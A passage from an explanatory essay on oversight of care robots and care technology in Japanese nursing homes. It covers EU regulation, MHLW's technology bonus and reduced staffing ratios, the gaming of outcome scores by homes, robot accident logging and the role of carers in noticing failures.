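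A trial lasting several months would address his main point better than a longer list of hazards. But it would cost more and delay the robot's release, which would be hard on a small company and on people the robot could help sooner. One compromise would be to certify the robot on laboratory tests and require a second review after a year of use.

### What European law adds

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces its Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, is binding on anyone who sells machinery there. ISO 13482 is not binding, but if the EU formally cites a standard, a maker that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements the standard covers. ISO's *Robotics* (2024) links the draft revision of ISO 13482 to both the directive and the regulation.

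The regulation goes further on some of the problems in the table. It requires makers to account for psychological stress from interacting with a machine, as well as dangerous contact. It also requires outside assessment of certain safety components that use machine learning and change their behaviour over time. A robot that learned when to stop might need this assessment, unlike a lift that runs while someone holds a button.

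The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, such as risk management and human oversight. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Whether the duties apply, and from which date, depends on what the system does. A mat that rings when someone steps on it probably isn't AI under the Act, while a companion robot designed to recognise emotions could be high-risk even though it poses no crushing hazard.

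### Should a safety standard certify usefulness?

The people who write safety standards can reasonably reply that slow set-up and hidden work aren't their job. A badly designed kettle can still deserve its safety mark. Usefulness also depends on the buyer much more than injuries such as trapped fingers do. A hoist that is too wide for Sakura's corridors may be ideal in a newer building, and refusing to certify it would deprive homes that could use it.

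There is also a practical reason to leave conversation out of safety standards. Engineers from competing companies and different countries can agree on how to measure the force of a closing bed, but they would struggle to agree on how much conversation a resident should have while it moves. Adding that question could delay the rules on force for years.

Standards bodies already separate safety from performance to some extent. In announcing a 2026 event on service and medical robots, the Royal Academy of Engineering listed safety, performance and interoperability standards separately. IEC 63310, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, sets performance criteria for assisted-living robots in a connected home. A maker could meet ISO 13482 by showing that a robot won't knock anyone over while fetching a glass, and use a performance test to show how reliably it brings the glass.

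This reply is convincing as long as buyers understand what each certificate covers. A manager choosing between two lifts may take a safety mark on one as a sign that the lift works well in care homes. The maker could prevent much of that confusion by publishing beside the mark how long a transfer takes (including fetching the lift from storage and returning it), how many staff it needs, which residents took part in the tests, and how many years the company will supply parts.

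## Who checks whether the technology serves care?

A safety certificate covers a machine as its maker tested it. Once the machine is in a Japanese care home, the home does most of the checking itself. It sets up a staff committee, measures some results and reports figures to MHLW every year. In return it can claim a bonus, and some homes can run with fewer staff.

### A bonus with two levels

The technology bonus dates from 2024, and homes claim it monthly for each resident. Ōita City's explanation of the rules for local care providers lists it as 10 units at the lower level and 100 at the higher. A unit is worth about 10 yen, so a home with 80 residents gets about 8,000 yen a month at the lower level and 80,000 at the higher.

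A home can claim the lower level once its committee has started work on improvements and staff are using care technology, even if nothing has improved yet. The higher level requires sensors for every resident, intercoms, record software and a clearer division of tasks among staff. After at least three months, the home must also show that working hours have fallen, that staff take at least as much paid leave as before, and that residents are no less satisfied. In a March 2024 notice reproduced by Kitakyushu City, MHLW added a questionnaire on residents' everyday and cognitive functioning.

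The bonus requires staff hours to improve but only requires that residents be no worse off. That is reasonable for a bonus meant to save labour, provided the home would notice if residents were worse off.

According to MHLW, 31.9 per cent of the main type of public nursing home claimed the lower level in August 2025, and 2.8 per cent claimed the higher. The cost of sensors helps explain the gap. At the median price of 150,000 yen each, sensors for 80 residents cost 12 million yen. The higher level brings in 864,000 yen a year more than the lower, so recovering that cost would take about 14 years. With a subsidy of three-quarters, it would take about three and a half years, not counting running costs.

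In interviews for MHLW's full report, a geriatric facility on the higher level said its care staff saw no need for a sensor at every bed. Some residents had no use for one, there were privacy concerns, and each extra device was one more to manage. In this case the objective "a sensor for every resident" came from the payment rule rather than from anyone who knew the residents.

### What the committees do

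The committee is supposed to bring such disagreements into the open. MHLW made these committees compulsory for residential services in 2024, with a three-year transition period, and 75.0 per cent of the residential services in the 2025 survey had one.

That figure is probably too high. Almost half of the 4,938 residential services came from the survey's extra sample, which was mostly bonus claimants, and a home can't claim the bonus without a committee. If nearly all the homes in the extra sample had one, the share in the main sample was only a little over half.

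Among all establishments with a committee, 49.3 per cent said it had helped to identify problems in daily work, and 22.4 per cent said they could now aim for better care. Only 9.9 per cent said it had led to more individual care and support for independence, and 13.1 per cent had noticed no effect. Establishments without a committee most often gave staff workload as the reason for not having one.

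A committee can notice when a device makes work harder. One private home told MHLW's interviewers that staff had used new equipment in ways its makers had not intended, which added to their work, so the committee and others changed how staff used it. At the geriatric facility, some residents set off so many alerts that staff had to go to their rooms repeatedly. Staff questionnaires helped to reveal the problem, and the facility bought cameras so that carers could check on residents before going to their rooms.

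But the same facility said that some staff were too busy to attend committee meetings. Another home partly avoids this problem by asking everyone to send in topics by smartphone beforehand. A night worker can then report a fault without coming in on her day off, though someone at the meeting still has to argue for fixing it.

### Could the figures reveal worse care?

Among bonus claimants, 61.2 per cent told MHLW that they had noticed less strain on staff, 32.1 per cent better care, and only 22.3 per cent fewer accidents and near misses. Apart from "other", MHLW's form listed only improvements, so a manager whose residents had fallen more often had no specific option for reporting it.

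MHLW analysed 8,534 of the yearly reports. Homes on the higher level averaged 3.96 hours of overtime per worker a month, compared with 4.78 on the lower level, and their staff took slightly more leave. But a home has to cut working hours to qualify for the higher level, so some of this difference follows from the rules. The analysis covered hours, leave and staffing but left out residents' satisfaction and functioning, although homes in the scheme are asked to measure both.

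The table shows how each measure could respond if care got worse.

| Measure | Could it reveal worse care? | How it could improve while care got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours and overtime | Rarely | Carers finish on time by talking less with residents |
| Paid leave | Rarely | The home covers absences with people who don't know the residents |
| Strain on staff | Sometimes, if carers are distressed by poor care | Carers stop doing tiring but useful tasks |
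| Residents' satisfaction | Yes, if residents can answer freely | The unhappiest residents are too ill to take part |
| Everyday functioning | Yes, but slowly | Healthier residents replace those who die or leave |
| Accidents and near misses | Yes, if staff notice and report them | Staff report less, or keep residents in their chairs |

A small home may not be able to measure satisfaction well, even though it looks like the best safeguard. Suppose a home asks ten residents to rate their wellbeing from 0 to 100 before and after it installs sensors, and individual changes typically vary by 20 points. The average could move by 12 points in either direction through chance alone. If average wellbeing really fell by 6 points, about one home in six would still record no fall. If it didn't change at all, about half of homes would record a fall and fail a test that allows none.

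Collecting the numbers takes time too. For the higher level, homes also record how long staff spend on each task. One nursing home told the interviewers that staff had to keep this record on top of their normal notes and that it wished the system could collect the data automatically. At another, which had tried the recording for two weeks, staff worried that residents would think they were playing with their phones. Among homes on the lower level, 35.5 per cent gave the burden of these surveys as a reason for not moving up.

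Prefectures have an even less direct view of care. In an MHLW-funded survey, *都道府県における生産性向上の取組に関する調査及び普及支援* (2026), NTT Data's consultants found that 18 of 23 prefectures with targets tracked how many homes had adopted care technology, and none tracked whether homes used it. Officials said outcomes were hard to turn into targets, which is true, but a prefecture that counts only adoption will record a hoist as a success even if staff never use it.

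### Nine-tenths of a worker

The most consequential use of these measures is to justify having fewer staff. According to the Cabinet Office, the care-home operator SOMPO Care proposed to a government working group in December 2021 that homes with advanced technology be allowed to run with fewer staff than the usual minimum. After trials in 2022 and 2023, MHLW rejected a uniform cut and proposed a conditional one. Since 2024, private homes and others in the same insurance category have been able to apply to employ 0.9 care or nursing workers, instead of one, for every three residents who need care.

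For a home with 90 such residents, the minimum falls from 30 full-time equivalents to 27. At the survey's average of about 146 working hours a month, the three workers no longer required would provide roughly 14 hours of work a day, or just under ten minutes for each resident.

The home must first use several kinds of technology and divide up tasks among its staff. Toyonaka City lists five safety conditions:

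- enough breaks and fair working conditions for staff
- a plan for emergencies, such as workers living nearby who can come in
- regular checks for faulty devices
- staff training
- individual visits to residents who need them

The home then runs a trial for at least three months. Hiroshima Prefecture explains that the home's committee afterwards compares data from before and during the trial to confirm that care is still good and staff are under less strain. MHLW's *第233回介護給付費分科会でのご意見を踏まえた審議報告記載事項の見直し案* adds that the committee must include people from several professions who provide care, and that the home may not go below the staffing level it reports after the trial.

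These protections are sensible, but the trial has a gap. The home must keep to the normal minimum throughout, which protects residents but means that the home tests the technology without testing the cut. It may learn that sensors save ten minutes per resident, but it can't learn how residents do without those ten minutes until the trial is over. From then on, the main check is the yearly report.

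### What happened in the homes with fewer staff

By mid-January 2026, only 27 homes had notified the authorities that they were using the relaxed ratio, out of more than 6,000 that could have applied. MHLW's analysis of the yearly reports covers eight of them. Their staff averaged 1.33 hours of overtime a month and 12.93 days of leave a year, both better than in homes that claimed the bonus. MHLW warns against drawing strong conclusions from so few homes. It published no figures on how their residents fared.

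When cleaning the data, MHLW's researchers also dropped any report with 0.9 or fewer workers per three residents, assuming it was a mistake, although 0.9 is exactly what the new rule allows. Seven of the eight homes gave a staffing figure, and the average was 0.90. Either the researchers made an exception for these homes, or the average was slightly above 0.9 and was rounded down. Using the same filter next year could remove the homes that had cut staff the most.

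Of six homes interviewed that were on the relaxed ratio, five gave their staffing, which ranged from 2.9 to 3.25 residents per care worker. The relaxed rule allows up to 3.33, so all five had more staff than it requires, and the home with 2.9 still had more than the ordinary rule requires.

One home had cut its night shift from three workers to two and added a worker in the morning. It said that residents received as much help as before, but that some staff now thought mostly about efficiency and spent less time with them. Another had added eight-hour night shifts to its sixteen-hour ones so staff could get some sleep, but had nobody to cover for sick workers. A third reported no loss of quality, though some residents felt the sensors were watching them all the time.

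None of the six described a serious accident, but these accounts come from the homes themselves. The loss of time with residents came up only because a manager chose to mention it, and no one could have found it in the published figures on hours, leave or staffing.

A separate rule lets some homes with sensors reduce their night staff. Of 170 homes using the rule, 37.1 per cent reported no problems, 31.8 per cent worried about coping with a disaster or other emergency, and 25.3 per cent worried about a resident suddenly becoming ill or distressed.

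MHLW has so far done less than it promised. In its plan for the 2025 survey, it said the government should check whether homes on the relaxed ratio continue to protect residents' safety, the quality of care and staff. That would require following residents of those 27 homes and of similar homes with normal staffing, and counting falls, pressure ulcers, hospital admissions and how long residents wait for help. With so few homes, the study would be cheap but might miss a moderate increase in a rare injury.

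### Paying for a score

Japan also pays some care providers according to how well residents keep their physical abilities. Homes measure this with the Barthel Index, which scores ten everyday activities, such as eating, walking and using the toilet, for a total between 0 and 100. They score residents twice, six months apart. MHLW revised this payment in 2024 to put more weight on outcomes, as Wakayama Prefecture notes. The average gain needed for the higher rate, adjusted for residents' starting ability, rose from 2 points to 3.

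Tracking residents' Barthel scores could catch a decline that the technology bonus is likely to miss. If staff begin to wheel residents to lunch because it is faster, overtime may fall and residents may not complain, but after six months some will have lost the ability to walk, which should lower their scores.

The score is easy to influence, however, because the home that receives the money also does the scoring. Most items go up in steps of 5 points. Suppose a home has 20 residents and, at the first assessment, staff give 12 of them the lower of two plausible scores on one activity. If staff give those 12 the higher score six months later, the home's average rises by 3 points, although no resident's abilities have changed. This can happen without anyone lying, since staff may be cautious about a new resident and more generous once they know her.

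A home could also raise its average by admitting people who are likely to improve, such as those recovering from a broken hip, instead of people with a progressive illness. The formula reduces this incentive by adding more points for residents who start with high scores and have little room to improve, and by leaving out the largest and smallest gains. But it can't adjust for everything a manager learns when meeting an applicant.

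Japan's rehabilitation hospitals show how hard it is to tell whether providers are choosing their patients or scoring them favourably. Since 2016, part of the hospitals' pay has depended on how much patients improve on a similar scale. Health ministry figures later showed that patients' scores on admission had fallen. The hospitals may have been accepting people with more severe disabilities, which would be welcome, or scoring similar people lower at the start. There is clearer evidence of favourable reporting in the United States, where a 2020 study by Prachi Sanghavi and colleagues compared nursing homes' own reports with hospital bills. It found that the homes had reported fewer than six in ten of the falls that led to major injuries.

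Tying payment to how well residents function can distort care even when everyone scores honestly. A resident in her last months will lose abilities however good her care is, and she may prefer a quiet afternoon to another walk down the corridor. Having an independent assessor score a random sample of residents would reduce overly favourable scoring, but only someone who knew this resident could judge whether the walk was good for her.

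### China's trials before wide use

A Chinese pilot programme requires more of the checking to happen before robots are widely used. The industry and civil affairs ministries launched it in 2025, and it pairs robot developers with organisations that will use their products. The robots must be tried in real homes and institutions. If a lift doesn't fit through a bedroom door, the developer should find out before selling hundreds of them. Trials with older people at home can also reveal problems that tests with dummies would miss.

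Japan also tests prototypes in care homes, but its bonus and relaxed ratio depend on what each home measures after buying a product. The Chinese approach spares homes some of that work, but the developer has invested in the robot and its partner was chosen to show that it works, so both have reason to count a completed trial as a success. Later buyers would need the results to include how many people stopped using the robot and why. A fixed-term trial would also miss problems that appear after the visiting engineers leave. A sensible system would use both approaches, starting with trials in real homes and following up a year later with checks by someone other than the seller or buyer.

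### Finding out after an accident

Some failures become visible only when they hurt someone. *Robot Accident Investigation* gives an imaginary example in which a neighbour finds an older woman collapsed on the floor at home while her care robot wanders around. The robot should have called for help. Her family would want to know why it didn't, and whether it caused the fall.

They can learn from an incident report when the neighbour found her and what people remember, but not what the robot detected. For that they would need a flight recorder for robots, which the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 and called an "ethical black box". *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft open standard. The recorder, which can be a separate device or part of the robot's software, securely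 stores what the sensors detected, what the control system decided and what the motors did.

With these three records, an investigator could tell apart failures that look the same from outside. If the sensors never registered the woman on the floor, the camera may have been faulty or pointed the wrong way. If they registered her but the robot's decision rule didn't trigger a call, somebody needs to examine that rule. If the rule triggered a call but none went out, the connection may have failed.

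*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) suggests also recording the robot's ethical reasoning just before an accident, so that an investigator can find out exactly why it made a wrong decision. This would work well for a robot like the Andersons' EthEl, whose scores and rules people can read. It would work less well for a humanoid controlled by a large neural network, because even a complete record of its millions of internal numbers may not explain why it moved.

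Winfield's team has tested the method by staging accidents. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one involving an upper-body exoskeleton, a wearable robotic device. Volunteers acted out the accident, one of them wearing the exoskeleton. Other volunteers played the investigators, who interviewed the injured person and the witnesses and then compared the testimony with the recorder's data to work out what had happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again.

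Staging an accident is a good way to discover that a log lacks a time stamp or that investigators don't know whom to interview. A real accident in a care home would be harder to investigate because the injured person may have dementia, the only witness may be a carer who fears for her job, and the log may belong to the company that made the robot. The home would need the right to read the log without the company's permission, and the company would need to store it in a form that others can read.

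A log can also mislead by leaving out the circumstances of an accident. Suppose a resident slips during a transfer, and the lift's log shows that the carer let go of the button for two seconds and then pressed it again. From the log alone, this looks like the carer's mistake. But the log doesn't include the other resident who was shouting for help, or the home's decision to cut the shift by one worker that month. To prevent the next accident, an investigator also has to check the rota and the alerts from other rooms.

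### The carer as overseer

Most oversight of care technology depends on a carer noticing that something is wrong. She is usually the first to see a resident wince while being lifted or climb around a sensor mat. But she can act on what she sees only if she is allowed to stop using the device, has time to report the problem and doesn't expect to be punished for doing so.

Sakura could easily act on its carers' objections to Hug and Paro, right or wrong, because it had only borrowed the machines. A home that has bought sensors for every bed to claim the higher bonus, or has reduced its staff because of them, has much more to lose by agreeing with a carer who says the sensors don't work.

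For devices left idle because staff refused to use them, MHLW's survey form lists possible reasons for the refusal, including resistance to new equipment, a preference for care by hand, worries about safety and a poor fit with the home's needs. The last two may be the problems oversight is meant to find. A manager who treats all of these reasons as "resistance" will respond with more training even when the device needs changing.

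Something similar may have happened in one of the homes on the relaxed ratio. Staff asked whether the home could hire more people and who would deal with an emergency, and the head of the home had to keep explaining that technology made the current staffing workable. Some residents also asked for a carer to visit at night, and staff kept explaining that they could see them on a monitor until the residents accepted this. These explanations may have been correct, but a home that answers every worry by explaining the system again won't find out when a worry is justified.

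Carers also risk taking the blame for a system they didn't choose. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest a failure in an automated system may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. A carer who misses one alert among 120 fits this description well, because she was responsible for answering it but someone else chose the threshold, the number of sensors and the number of staff.

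Carers can still be at fault. A worker who switches off a handset to watch a film does wrong, however badly the manager set up the sensors. Investigators can distinguish a carer's fault from a fault in the setup by asking whether another trained carer on the same shift could reasonably have done better. If not, disciplining the carer won't prevent the next accident, and it will teach colleagues not to report near misses.

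A home could give its carers real authority by letting anyone on shift stop using a device with a particular resident without asking first. The carer would have to make sure the resident is safe and leave a one-line note. The committee would read the notes each month and tell staff what it had changed. Some carers would stop using a device that was doing no harm, and the committee would see this in the notes too.

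The rule would still depend on having enough staff. In the home that cut its night shift from three workers to two, a carer who switched off an unreliable sensor would have to check on the resident herself, without the time that a third worker used to free up.
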